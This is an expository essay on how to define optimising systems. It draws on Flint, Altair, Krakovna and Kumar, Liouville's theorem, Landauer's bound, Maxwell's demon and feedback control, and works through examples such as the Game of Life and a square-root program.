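Perturbing a system rules out some orderings that were made up to fit its behaviour. Suppose someone watches moving billiard balls come to rest and ranks their final arrangement highest. If they repeat the run and nudge a ball, the balls will stop in a lower-ranked arrangement. But someone who knows the full rule for how the balls move can rank every state by how soon the balls will stop, and the balls will move up that ranking after any nudge.

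One compromise is to treat an ordering as a series of nested target sets. For Ngo's traveller, these might be all states above 100 kilometres an hour, then above 200, and so on. The traveller enters each set in turn and returns to it after being delayed. This keeps Flint's test of recovery without requiring a final destination, though somebody still has to choose the ordering.

### Ruling out trivial targets

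In *Draft detecting optimization*, Altair tries to show why an ordering invented after the event should carry little weight. The argument starts with a coin that lands heads twenty times in a row. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, but it has the same chance of producing any other particular sequence of twenty flips. The low probability alone therefore doesn't explain why twenty heads look suspicious.

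Altair's answer is that they suggest a plausible rival explanation, a coin that always lands heads. Suppose the prior probability of a fair coin is 0.999 and that of an always-heads coin is 0.0001. The always-heads coin makes the result certain, while the fair coin gives it a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. After twenty heads, the odds in favour of the always-heads coin are therefore

0.0001 × 1,048,576 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 105 to 1.

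If the coin instead produces an irregular sequence, someone could propose that it was rigged to produce exactly that sequence. But there are 1,048,576 such proposals, one for each possible sequence. If we split the same prior probability of 0.0001 equally among them, the odds after the flips are still about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, and the sequence is no evidence of rigging.

To extend this to other systems, Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string of symbols. A string is incompressible if its shortest program is about as long as the string itself, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that incompressible sequences serve as a model of independent random events. Most strings are close to incompressible because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program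 more than ten bits shorter than itself.

Suppose a system of 1,000 cells, each holding 0 or 1, ends with every cell at 0. A program that specifies "all zeros" as the target might take 50 bits. If the system instead ends in an irregular pattern, a program that specifies that pattern as the target has to list it in full, so it takes about 1,050 bits. Altair's proposal halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit. Chance gives either result a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The all-zeros hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so it beats chance by a factor of 2⁹⁵⁰. The irregular hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, so it loses to chance by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion.

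This makes an invented target improbable but not impossible, as Altair intends, because somebody could write a program to pursue any ordering. Altair also expects real targets to be fairly simple. If an optimising process contains a representation of its ordering, the representation must be much smaller than the whole state, since the process is only part of the system. Dingle and Hutter (2026) offer some support with a different argument in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*. They argue that, under certain circumstances, the best and worst solutions to an optimisation problem are more likely than others to be simple.

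Altair's method works less well when applied only to a system's final state. A row of cells that started at all zeros and never changed has a very simple final state, but it has not converged on anything. Altair partly deals with this by proposing to look for a decrease in complexity over time. A grown tree presents the opposite problem, because the exact arrangement of its leaves and branches is extremely complicated. The set of fully grown trees may have a short description, so it makes more sense to apply the method to the target than to the state the system happens to reach.

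The verdict also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose a machine is wired to restore an irregular pattern in 1,000 cells whenever someone disturbs it. To an observer who sees only the cells, the pattern looks like the product of chance. But a description that includes the wiring contains the pattern twice, in the wiring and in the cells, so a program can save nearly 1,000 bits by generating the second copy from the first. The observer could also discover the machine by changing a few cells and seeing them restored. Altair lists testing the system in other environments and inspecting its internal structure as further ways to detect optimisation.

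Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, and no program can calculate it for every string. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when comparing 50 bits with 1,050 but could decide a close comparison. Description length is therefore a good reason to reject elaborate targets that someone has fitted to a result, but it does not identify one correct target.

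The verdict also depends on what the observer already knows. Altair imagines dropping probes onto a planet covered in fog and finding that they gather in a few places. This would surprise someone who expected them to stay where they landed, but not someone with a map of the craters. The probes roll to the same places in both cases, but Altair accepts that a measure of optimisation is relative to the observer's expectations.

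### Solving a problem in one step

A program can minimise (*x*² − 2)² symbolically, without ever having a guess to improve. In a comment, Wentworth used this kind of case to object to the role of time in Flint's definition, and thought it would be very surprising if optimisation had to involve time when the original problem does not.

One reply is that the computer still passes through a series of physical states as the program runs. The memory cell for the answer might contain anything beforehand and contains 1.414 afterwards, so many starting states do lead to a few final ones. But a program that prints 1.414 without solving anything has the same effect on that cell. Their outputs differ only when someone changes the problem. If the 2 becomes a 3, the solver prints 1.732 and the other program still prints 1.414.

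The one-step solver also recovers poorly from interference. If someone changes the 2 to a 3 after the program has differentiated the function, the program prints the wrong answer and stops, whereas gradient descent would correct a change to its guess. By Flint's standard, the solver is at best a weak optimising system, even though it finds the exact minimum when left undisturbed.

Many methods combine the two approaches. To solve *x*² − 2*x* − 1 = 0, a program can use the quadratic formula, which gives (2 + √8) ÷ 2 as the positive solution. It might find √8 by repeatedly correcting a guess, then add 2 and divide by 2 directly. The program recovers if someone disturbs the guess, but not if someone disturbs the final division. The repeated corrections reduce the error in √8, which is only part of the problem.

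Wentworth thinks much reasoning involves optimising small problems step by step within a larger procedure that does not itself work by gradual improvement. If an AI system worked this way, giving each small optimiser the right objective would not necessarily give the whole system the right objective.

Wentworth's objection shows that Flint's definition does not cover everything people call optimisation. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the definition describes physical processes that keep correcting themselves. Whether an answer is the best one is a separate question, because that depends on the problem and not on the process that produced the answer.

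### Whether the perturbation clause adds anything

In a review, Kosoy called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor in dynamical systems theory. Flint acknowledged the connection but was unsure whether the theory covered systems that converge in some dimensions and not in others. Kosoy replied that it does, and that such attractors are completely standard.

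The perturbation clause would add something if it also covered changes to the dynamics. In Flint's square-root program, overwriting the guess changes the state, whereas increasing the step size from 0.001 to 0.14 changes the rule that updates it. With the larger step size, the program can end up alternating between two wrong values, even from a guess that used to lead to the right one, and this could not be predicted from the old basin alone.

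*Optimal Response for Hyperbolic Systems by the fast adjoint response method* (2025) considers two ways to perturb the map that takes each state to the next. One combines the map with a smooth transformation that moves each state only slightly, and the other adds a term to the map.

Steady interference with the square-root program has the same effect as an added term. Suppose someone adds 0.1 to the guess after every update. A single addition would do no lasting harm, because the guess would stay well inside its basin. Repeated additions make the guess settle where the program's corrections cancel them, at about 3.15 instead of 1.41. If the additions are only 0.0001, it settles at about 1.42. Requiring a system to stay near its target under continuing interference is therefore not redundant.

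Whether this rescues Flint's clause depends on what is described as state and what is described as rule. Flint takes the state of a running program to be the arrangement of all the atoms in the computer. This includes the memory cells that hold the step size, so changing the step size changes the state. The rule is then the laws of physics, which nobody can alter, and Kosoy's objection applies again. Someone who keeps adding 0.1 is still a source of perturbations, but only if that person is described as outside the system.

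Ngo raised a separate problem about measuring the size of perturbations. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can turn off a powerful AI system. Ngo argued that any useful measure of size would have to depend on which part of the system is doing the optimising, a question Flint's definition was meant to avoid. We can do without such a measure by listing the changes each system survives instead of adding them up, but then we can't rank many pairs of systems by robustness.

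### An exact test case: Conway's Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* tests these ideas in a world whose states and rule are fully specified. The Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

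Krakovna and Kumar matched some of Flint's examples to well-known patterns in the game.

| Flint's example | Pattern in Life | What the pattern does | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | Stays as it is | No |
| Satellite | Glider | Travels across the grid, but does not return to its path after a disturbance | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys gliders that run into it and regains its shape | Yes |
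| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Seeks out other patterns and destroys them | Yes |

Nothing in the rules separates an agent from its environment, so Krakovna and Kumar introduce an operation that puts a chosen pattern, *p*, into a surrounding board, *c*. The result, *c*(*p*), is the same as *p* in the area that the pattern occupies, including a margin of one cell around it, and the same as *c* everywhere else. They then define robustness in terms of a set of possible surroundings, *C*, and a set of target boards, *P*:

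*p* is robust for *P* within *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the game started from *c*(*p*) reaches a board in *P*.

For the eater, *C* might contain boards with only the eater and gliders heading towards it, and *P* might contain a single board with only the eater. The basin of attraction is the largest *C* for which the definition holds.

All the perturbations are present at the start. For example, a distant glider may be on course to hit the pattern after 500 steps. Krakovna and Kumar accept that some outside interference probably can't be represented this way. Within their scheme, though, Kosoy is right, because being robust to a set of perturbations is the same as having those surroundings in the basin.

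The definition also allows trivial targets. For any pattern, let *P* be the set of all boards that contain it in its starting place. Every starting board is already in *P*, so the pattern is robust in all possible surroundings without doing anything. Excluding such cases requires *P* to be small, but Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure its size. They consider counting the boards in *P*, counting the live cells on them, measuring the area these cells occupy, and using Kolmogorov complexity.

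The way a system is described affects how retargetable it appears. A glider gun is a pattern that repeatedly sends out gliders, and turning it through a right angle sends them to a different quarter of the board. This is a large change if measured by the number of cells altered, but a small one if measured by the length of the instruction "rotate the gun". Krakovna and Kumar's other example is a pattern that works as a computer, which can be given a new target by changing its input. A stray glider that altered the input would also change the target, so they suggest that it may be difficult for a pattern to be both highly retargetable and highly robust.

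Krakovna and Kumar's original table also compared the growth of entropy to death in the Game of Life, and counted both as optimising systems. A reader objected that there are too many ways to be dead or disordered for either to be a small target. They replied that by death they had meant only the empty board, and that its basin was the boards with no group of more than three live cells. That limit is slightly too high, because three live cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever. But isolated groups of one or two do die, so the empty board is a very small target with a large basin.

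Krakovna and Kumar then noticed that the same is true of every finite pattern. For example, a board could have a block and, at each of twenty places far from it and from one another, either one live cell or none. There are more than a million such boards, and all of them turn into the block on its own after one step, because a live cell with no neighbours dies. The stray cells behave like the variables that reset themselves to 0, but their behaviour follows from the actual rule of the game, so nobody can dismiss it as a false description. Krakovna and Kumar thought a definition that included every finite pattern would not be very interesting, and edited the post to drop the empty board as an example.

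The reader was content to keep it, and compared the situation to two planets about to collide twenty light years from Earth. The universe as a whole converges on a collision whatever people on Earth do, but that does not make the people part of the process. An observer can analyse two regions separately if neither can affect the other before one of them reaches its target. On this approach, the disappearance of the stray cells is a real case of convergence, but the block has no part in it. An eater does take part in destroying a glider, because without it the glider would have carried on across the board.

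## The physical cost of converging on a target

*The ground of optimization* describes an optimising system as "physically closed", meaning that it contains everything involved in the process. Taken literally, this conflicts with physics. As far as anyone knows, the basic laws of motion are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never become the same state. One reader concluded that no closed physical system meets the essay's definition.

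Under a reversible rule, each state has only one predecessor. A closed system that follows such a rule can't converge from a larger basin to a smaller attractor, because at least two states would have to lead to the same one. A ball can still come to rest at the bottom of a valley because it is only part of a closed system. As the number of states available to the ball falls, the number available to its surroundings rises.

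### Liouville's theorem

The full state of a mechanical system consists of the positions and momenta (mass times velocity) of all its parts. Physicists call the space of these states phase space. Suppose we know only that a system's state lies in a certain region of phase space. Every point in the region moves as time passes, and the region may stretch, bend or fold, but Liouville's theorem states that its volume never changes.

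For a single particle on a line, with position *q* and momentum *p*, phase space is a plane and the volume is an area. If *H* is the particle's energy, written as a function of *q* and *p*, the laws of motion are

rate of change of *q* = ∂*H*/∂*p*, and rate of change of *p* = −∂*H*/∂*q*.

The proportional rate at which a small area grows is the divergence of this flow:

∂/∂*q* (∂*H*/∂*p*) + ∂/∂*p* (−∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0.

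The two terms cancel because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The forum post *Liouville's theorem and the second law* proves the same result by following a tiny rectangle of states. Over a very short time, one side lengthens by the same proportion as the other shortens, so the area stays the same.

The theorem strictly limits convergence. Suppose a target set has a thousandth of the volume of its basin. The states that started in the basin always fill a region as large as the basin, so at most a thousandth of them can be in the target at any one moment. Flint's definition, however, requires all the states that start in the basin to end up in the target.

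### A ball with and without friction

Without friction, a ball released on the side of a valley rolls through the bottom, climbs the other side, and keeps going back and forth for ever. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, its distance *x* from the lowest point obeys approximately

*x*″ = −*x*

in suitable units, where *x*″ is its acceleration. On a graph of velocity against position, each state travels round a circle. A patch of possible starting states goes round like a sticker on a wheel and stays the same size.

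Friction proportional to the velocity, *x*′, adds a term:

*x*″ = −*x* − *gx*′.

The divergence is now −*g* instead of zero, so an area *A* shrinks as

*A*(*t*) = *A*(0)*e*^(−*gt*).

With *g* = 0.1, a patch of starting states shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original area by time 100, after about sixteen swings. Its width in every direction falls to about 0.7 per cent of the original. *Hamiltonian Chaos* (2025), a review of chaotic motion in physics, calls systems that shrink such patches dissipative and systems that preserve their volume conservative.

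Contraction alone does not bring all starting states to one point. A puck sliding on a flat table with the same friction obeys *x*″ = −*gx*′, and its patch of starting states loses area at the same rate. But the patch collapses into a line, because pucks that start in different places generally stop in different places. Friction acts directly only on velocity. As *Remarks on NonHamiltonian Statistical Mechanics* explains, the oscillator collapses in both directions because its motion keeps rotating the patch, which exposes each side of it to the friction in turn. In the valley, the slope causes this rotation. A flat billiard table has no slope, so its balls have no preferred resting place.

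The equation with friction describes only the ball as a whole and leaves out the molecules of the ball, the ground and the air, whose collisions make up the friction. This is why it seems to violate Liouville's theorem. The textbook *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) traces dissipation in general to this kind of omission, in which a model keeps a few variables of an underlying system that conserves volume and drops the rest.

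The omitted molecules can easily take up the missing volume. In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a fixed amount of energy can make a ball move in relatively few ways, but can warm the ball and its surroundings in vastly more. A 100-gram ball that comes to rest one metre lower releases about one joule of heat. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 0.0033 joules per kelvin. Entropy measures how widely a system's probability is spread over its states, and one bit equals 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. The heat therefore adds about 3.4 × 10²⁰ bits, while narrowing the ball's position and velocity each to a millionth of their original ranges removes only about 40.

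In some models, phase-space volume shrinks at exactly the rate at which the surroundings gain entropy. *The Equivalence of Dissipation from Gibbs' Entropy Production with Phase-Volume Loss* (2015) finds this for an oscillator connected to a simulated thermostat. But *Nonequilibrium and irreversibility* (2013) warns that the rate of contraction depends partly on how one measures volume, and that in some models it includes an extra term that is not entropy production. Shrinking volume is a reliable sign that a model has left something out, but it doesn't always give the exact amount of entropy that has gone into the omitted part.

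### How merging can be an appearance

A small model shows how part of a reversible system can converge. A ball has four possible positions, numbered 1 to 4. Each slot in a row of ten holds a number from 1 to 4. Each step swaps the ball's position with the number in the next slot. After the tenth slot, the process returns to the first. This rule is reversible because repeating a swap undoes it.

Suppose every slot starts at 1. Wherever the ball begins, after one step it is at position 1 and the first slot holds the ball's old position. If someone then moves the ball to 4, the next swap returns it to 1 and puts the 4 in another slot. An observer who sees only the ball will see four starting states merge into one and the ball recover promptly from every disturbance. But no states have merged when the slots are included, because the slots hold the ball's earlier positions.

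The recovery depends on having slots that hold 1. A ball that started at 3 goes back to 3 at the eleventh step, when it reaches the first slot again. With a million slots, this would happen at step 1,000,001. Each disturbance also uses up a slot, and once all ten are used, the ball moves among positions left over from earlier disturbances. If the slots hold random numbers from the start, the ball never converges.

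### The second law and coarse-graining

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase. Liouville's theorem doesn't imply this by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* explains, the theorem implies that entropy stays constant if it measures the spread of probability over fully detailed states.

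Physicists usually derive an increase in entropy by coarse-graining, which means grouping detailed states together and recording only which group the system is in. A compact region of phase space may spread into a tangle of thin threads that has the same volume but passes through many more groups. Someone who records only the groups treats every state in them as possible, so the entropy they calculate goes up.

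The Encyclopedia lists justifying this step among the main problems for one standard approach to statistical mechanics. The usual defence is that our observations can't detect the fine threads. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) make the more specific assumption that the probability of moving from one group to another depends only on the present group and not on the system's earlier history. From this they prove a version of the second law. They note that nobody has a general account of which groupings of real physical systems satisfy the assumption.

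This dispute affects the explanation of why entropy rises, but not the limit on convergence, which follows from Liouville's theorem alone. If every detailed state in one group evolves into a state in a second group, the second group must be at least as large as the first. A ball on a slope above cool ground can end up at the bottom with the ground slightly warmer because about 2^(3.4 × 10²⁰) times as many detailed states fit the final description as the initial one.

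### Landauer's bound

Computers provide a more exact case. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer considered an operation that resets a bit to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two logical states become one, so the computer's surroundings must end up with at least twice as many possible states. If the surroundings are a heat bath at absolute temperature *T*, they must receive heat of at least

*kT* ln 2

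for each random bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The Encyclopedia describes a box containing a single molecule that behaves as such a bit. A partition divides the box in half, and the bit is 0 when the molecule is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To reset the bit, one removes the partition, reinserts it at the far right, and slowly pushes it back to the middle. The molecule ends up on the left wherever it started. It strikes the partition on the way, and pushing against these collisions takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, which passes into the heat bath. Removing the partition and putting it straight back in the middle would destroy the old record without any work, but it would leave the bit random. The work is needed to put the bit into a particular state, as convergence requires.

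Similarly, if the 64 bits that store the guess in Flint's square-root program could start with any value but always end with the same answer, the surroundings must absorb 64 bits of entropy. This releases at least about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat. Near the root, each update reduces the number of possible values for the guess by about 1.6 per cent, which removes about 0.023 bits of entropy.

A program can avoid this dissipation by keeping the information it would otherwise erase. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2003) explains that one can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps, provided that it keeps a copy of its input. In principle, it could then run with as little dissipation as one likes. Runs that started at 1 and 3 would both produce 1.414, but the computer's full memory would not converge, because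 it would still hold the different starting values.

Some reversible computers work like frictionless billiard balls, with collisions carrying out the logic. Bennett notes that their trajectories cannot merge and that they have to be isolated from heat and noise. Such a machine keeps a trace of every disturbance. Repair, by contrast, takes many damaged states to a few sound ones. Ebtekar and Hutter list healing and error correction, along with overwriting, as operations that are irreversible unless the system has blank memory to hold the information that would otherwise be lost. Recovery from perturbations, which Flint's definition emphasises, therefore either uses blank memory or is irreversible. In 2003 Bennett thought that research on the thermodynamics of error correction was still at an early stage.

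Not everyone accepts Landauer's bound as a general law. In *Eaters of the lotus*, Norton (2005) argues that existing proofs cover only a restricted class of erasure procedures, and that the entropy increase in them comes from an irreversible expansion that nobody has shown to be necessary. Removing the partition, which lets the molecule spread through the whole box, is such an expansion. Bennett had already argued, in answer to earlier critics, that whether such an expansion wastes anything depends on the data. If the bit was already random, the molecule could have been on either side, and the procedure only transfers one bit of entropy to the surroundings. The procedure wastes *kT* ln 2 if the bit had a known value, because it discards that knowledge.

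John Earman and Norton also objected that the bound cannot explain why the second law holds. If we assume that a memory device obeys the second law, the bound is redundant, and if we don't, the bound has no support. Bennett concedes that this objection has some merit and defends the bound mainly as an aid to understanding. The disagreement matters little for convergence. If a system and its surroundings together obey reversible laws, two states of the system can become one only if the difference between them passes to the surroundings. The remaining dispute is about how best to derive the figure of *kT* ln 2.

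The surroundings can absorb the entropy in forms other than heat. Bennett mentions that a computer could export entropy by scrambling the arrangement of something nearby. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes a version of the bound for any conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, though this is part of a far more speculative theory that extends to consciousness and gravity.

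These minimums are tiny compared with the energy real processes use. Suppose the builders of a house have to find 1,000 bricks, each of which might be in any of a million places, and put them in their proper positions. This removes about 20,000 bits of uncertainty, which must release at least about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules of heat. A resting person gives off about 100 joules every second. The bound implies that building a house must release some heat, but it explains almost nothing about why building one is hard.

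### Heat, memory and existing information

In an Alignment Forum post that arose from work with Ebtekar, Daniel C describes three ways an agent can reduce the entropy of part of the world without reducing the total. The agent can expel heat, store the entropy in its own memory, or use information it already has. The ball and the square-root program expel heat.

The classic example of using memory is Maxwell's demon, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell introduced in an 1867 letter. In the version that Daniel C uses, a wall with a small door divides a box of gas. The demon opens the door when a molecule approaches from the left and closes it when one approaches from the right, until all the gas is on the right. The demon thus makes the gas converge from a huge number of arrangements to a much smaller number, apparently without using energy.

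The demon uses up memory as it sorts the molecules. A molecule now on the right may have been there all along, or may have come through the door. If the laws are reversible, these two histories must end in different states. The molecule's present position is the same in both, so the demon's record must differ. Oliver Penrose showed in 1970, and Bennett rediscovered in 1982, that a finite memory eventually fills up, and the demon must then either stop or clear some of it, which pushes entropy into the surroundings. Moving a gas from the whole of a box into half of it takes one bit of memory per molecule, so a gigabyte would be enough for the air in a cube about seven thousandths of a millimetre across.

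A simple mechanical device doesn't avoid the problem. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a trapdoor held shut by a weak spring, which molecules could push open from one side only. Their collisions heat the spring until it is as warm as the gas, and the door then flaps at random and lets molecules through in both directions. A one-way bottle cap without a power supply would fail for this reason.

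Daniel C's remaining method relies on mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives you about another. Suppose there are three coins, each equally likely to be heads or tails. A demon with three blank bits of memory wants them all to be heads, so it copies the arrangement into its memory and then turns over every coin it recorded as tails. The total entropy is the memory's entropy plus the coins' entropy, minus their mutual information.

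| Stage | Entropy of memory | Entropy of coins | Mutual information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| After copying | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| After turning the coins | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Both steps are reversible. The second reduces the entropy of the coins without increasing the entropy of anything else, because it uses up only the mutual information between the coins and the record. A demon that already had the record could start with the second step.

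The demon does make a saving when it uses its information, but it must have acquired that information first. Ebtekar and Hutter show that, apart from minor fluctuations, the mutual information between two systems does not increase while they are not interacting. The demon must therefore have examined the coins earlier, or something else must have affected both, and either way it needed blank memory for the record. Using existing information is better seen as the second step of the Maxwell's demon process, after acquiring it, than as a separate source of order. Daniel C also describes the demon in these two steps. A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd limits how much a controller can gain from such information.

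Records also go out of date. If someone turns over one of the coins after the demon has finished, the old record doesn't show which one. The demon has to look again and use more memory. Daniel C writes about agents, but the argument doesn't require one. The row of slots beside the ball acts as a memory in the same sense, though it has no knowledge or goals.

### Entropy without an observer's probabilities

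The figures for the coins assume that each was equally likely to be heads or tails. If an observer knew how they lay, the coins' entropy would be zero by the usual definition. But what a demon can do with its memory should not depend on what somebody else believes about it. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore use algorithmic entropy, which assigns a value to each state. If the groups of detailed states are equal in size, the algorithmic entropy of a group is the Kolmogorov complexity of its description.

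Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate the difference with a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Afterwards, the robot can do either a full battery's worth of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of its actual state shows which. The usual entropy, calculated over both possibilities, suggests that it can do half a battery's worth.

This also changes how much memory counts as used. Suppose a demon's memory contains a million bits that look random but came from a short program. Their algorithmic entropy is about the length of that program. In principle, the demon could replace the bits with the program and use the freed space for further measurements. It could also compress waste heat that still has some pattern, but Daniel C notes that it must do so before the heat mixes with the surroundings. If the bits have no pattern, the demon can free the space only by pushing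 the entropy elsewhere.

However, a demon that finds no pattern in its memory usually cannot prove that none exists. Algorithmic entropy shows what is physically possible, which may be far more than any particular system can achieve.

The value also depends on the choice of computer, by at most the length of the program that makes one computer imitate another. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a deliberately extreme case, a program of 12 gibibytes, or about 10¹¹ bits, which corresponds to less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. This is negligible compared with the 3.4 × 10²⁰ bits from a rolling ball, but far larger than the 20,000 bits for the builders' bricks. Practical imitation programs are much shorter, but for three coins the choice of computer could still easily change the answer. Algorithmic entropy is therefore close to objective for large physical systems but not for very small ones. It still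 depends on how one groups the detailed states, and it does not determine which states count as a target.

### Flint's two repairs

Flint noticed part of the problem, which is that anything sealed in a chamber for long enough decays into a uniform gas. In that sense, he writes, there are no optimising systems. He does not think this is serious, because engineers can say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will eventually disintegrate. He still suggests two possible fixes, an outside power source and a time limit *T*.

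The time limit deals with eventual decay, because the builders' chamber contains a finished house for some years and *T* can fall within them. Merging remains a problem because Liouville's theorem holds at every moment. If the configurations are complete physical states of a closed chamber, the target set must be at least as large as the basin at any value of *T*. The reader who objected to closed systems made this point with a mushroom growing from a spore in a sealed container. The grown mushroom, together with the heat it has given off, can be in a larger number of detailed states than the spore and its food could.

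A time limit works only if the description also leaves out some detail. We can describe the chamber by the positions of its bricks and ignore the exact motions of its molecules. Many starting arrangements of bricks then lead to one final arrangement, while the differences between them remain in the motions of the molecules. Flint insists on studying whole systems, and there is good reason to include the builders, but nothing will converge if the description tracks every detail.

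An outside power source avoids the conflict more directly by making the system open, but power alone is not enough. A perfectly insulated oven with a steady electricity supply keeps getting hotter. In reply to the same reader, Thomas Kwa proposed adding an entropy sink, somewhere for the entropy to go. If the basin is 2^*X* times as large as the target set, the sink must absorb at least *X* bits. Flint's tree is in a sealed region, but it needs sunlight from outside and has to lose heat.

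The van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of oscillation that sustains itself, shows what a supply makes possible. It obeys

*x*″ = *μ*(1 − *x*²)*x*′ − *x*,

where *μ* is a positive number. As *Spectral bounds on the entropy flow rate and Lyapunov exponents* (2025) shows, its phase-space area changes at a proportional rate of −*μ*(*x*² − 1). When *x* is between −1 and 1, the area expands and the oscillator gains energy. Outside that range, the area contracts and the oscillator loses energy. Small swings grow and large ones shrink until both settle into the same cycle. This is the true limit cycle that an idealised satellite lacks, and it lasts only as long as something supplies the energy.

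Ebtekar and Hutter describe an imaginary organism that lives on order instead of energy. Its memory holds twenty characters, fifteen of which are blank. It swaps twelve of the blanks for twelve characters of junk in its environment and writes a copy of its genome in the space it has cleared. With only three blanks left, it swaps its junk for the string "YummyAlphabetSoup", which it then compresses to five characters, so that it has fifteen blanks again. Every step is reversible. The organism's food is any string with a pattern that it can compress. If it keeps picking up strings that it can't compress, it runs out of blanks and starves.

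### The universe as a whole

The universe has no surroundings to supply it with power or absorb its entropy. This fits Flint's view that it is an extremely weak optimising system at best. Wentworth added in a comment that the universe wanders between configurations and usually ends up in those of maximum entropy because they are so common, not because it is pushed towards them.

Liouville's theorem supports the verdict but also extends it to other cases. A closed system can bring nearly all of its starting states into a target only if the target is nearly as large as the set of starting states. Maximum entropy is such a target, but a finished house is not. In a valley sealed off with its ball, ground and air, the ball being at the bottom is also such a target, because it is there in almost all of the detailed states with the same total energy. Flint had accepted the ball as an optimising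 system but excluded rotting leaves because they merely show entropy increasing, and Christiano's comment was a reply to this. If we count complete states, none of these cases qualifies as optimisation. The ball qualifies only when we describe it by its own position and velocity and treat the rest as surroundings.

In an ergodic system, a typical trajectory eventually passes through every region of the available states and spends time in each in proportion to its size. *Defining optimization* says that optimisation is in some sense impossible in such a system, because every trajectory eventually spreads out and leaves any target it reaches. Ebtekar and Hutter point out that an ergodic system tends towards maximum entropy in both the distant past and the distant future, so ergodicity cannot explain why entropy was lower yesterday than it is today. Explaining that requires a special starting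 condition, which for our universe was very low entropy at the Big Bang. Sunlight, food and blank memory are remnants of that low entropy. Similarly, the toy ball converges only because its slots all started at 1.

Convergence on a small target is therefore always local, meaning that some part of the world outside the description takes up the entropy. Whether it is also temporary depends on the timescale. In principle, the ground's heat could gather under the resting ball and throw it a metre back up the slope. The chance of finding it there at any given moment is about one in 10 to the power of 10²⁰, so in practice the ball will stay where it is. The builders' house might last a century, and a tree without light may die within months.

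The ball needs no energy to stay at the bottom of the valley because it is at equilibrium there. If someone pushes it up the slope, the push supplies the energy that the ball later loses as heat. A tree that loses a branch to a saw gets no energy from the cut, so it has to regrow the branch using its own reserves and sunlight. Even an undamaged tree needs a continuous supply of energy to stay alive. Heylighen's definition of a goal requires an attractor far from equilibrium, so it includes the tree and excludes the ball.

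## Feedback, stability and goal-directedness in cybernetics and biology

A supply of energy can keep a system away from equilibrium, but something else must determine which state it stays in. A heater that runs constantly, for example, keeps warming a room that is already too hot. Negative feedback pushes a system back towards a particular state, with a strength that depends on how far the system has departed from it. The founders of cybernetics proposed that purpose could be understood in terms of negative feedback, and philosophers and biologists have argued ever since about what else purpose might require.

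### How negative feedback works

Suppose a controller keeps a quantity near some reference value, and call the difference between the two the error. At each step the controller removes half of the error, and then a constant disturbance adds 1. If the error at the start of a step is *e*, the error at the end is

*e*/2 + 1.

An error of 10 becomes 6, then 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. An error of 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Both sequences approach 2, where the controller removes 1 at each step and the disturbance adds 1. The distance from 2 halves at each step, so 2 is an attractor, and its basin of attraction includes every possible error.

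Engineers call this a proportional controller, because its correction is proportional to the error. It cannot hold the error at 0, because it makes no correction when the error is 0, and the disturbance would push the error up again. For a similar reason, Flint's square-root program settled at 3.15 instead of 1.41 when someone kept adding 0.1 to its guess.

If the controller removes a fraction *k* of the error and the disturbance adds *d*, the error settles at *d*/*k*, provided that *k* is between 0 and 2. With *d* = 1 and a starting error of 10, the results are:

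| Fraction removed, *k* | Next four errors | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 4, 3, 2.5 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 1.5 | −4, 3, −0.5, 1.25 | Settles at about 0.67 |
| 2 | −9, 10, −9, 10 | Alternates for ever |
| 2.5 | −14, 22, −32, 49 | Grows without limit |

A larger *k* makes the correction stronger and leaves a smaller error, but above *k* = 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. To remove the remaining error, controllers usually add a second correction, proportional to the running total of past errors. The total keeps changing until the error reaches 0, and by then the second correction cancels the disturbance by itself.

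### The thermostat and the governor

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, a reference page by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, uses the thermostat as its standard example and treats the setting as the goal. A dial set to 20 degrees stays there whether the room is at 15 or 25, so part of the device corresponds to the target temperature, not the current one.

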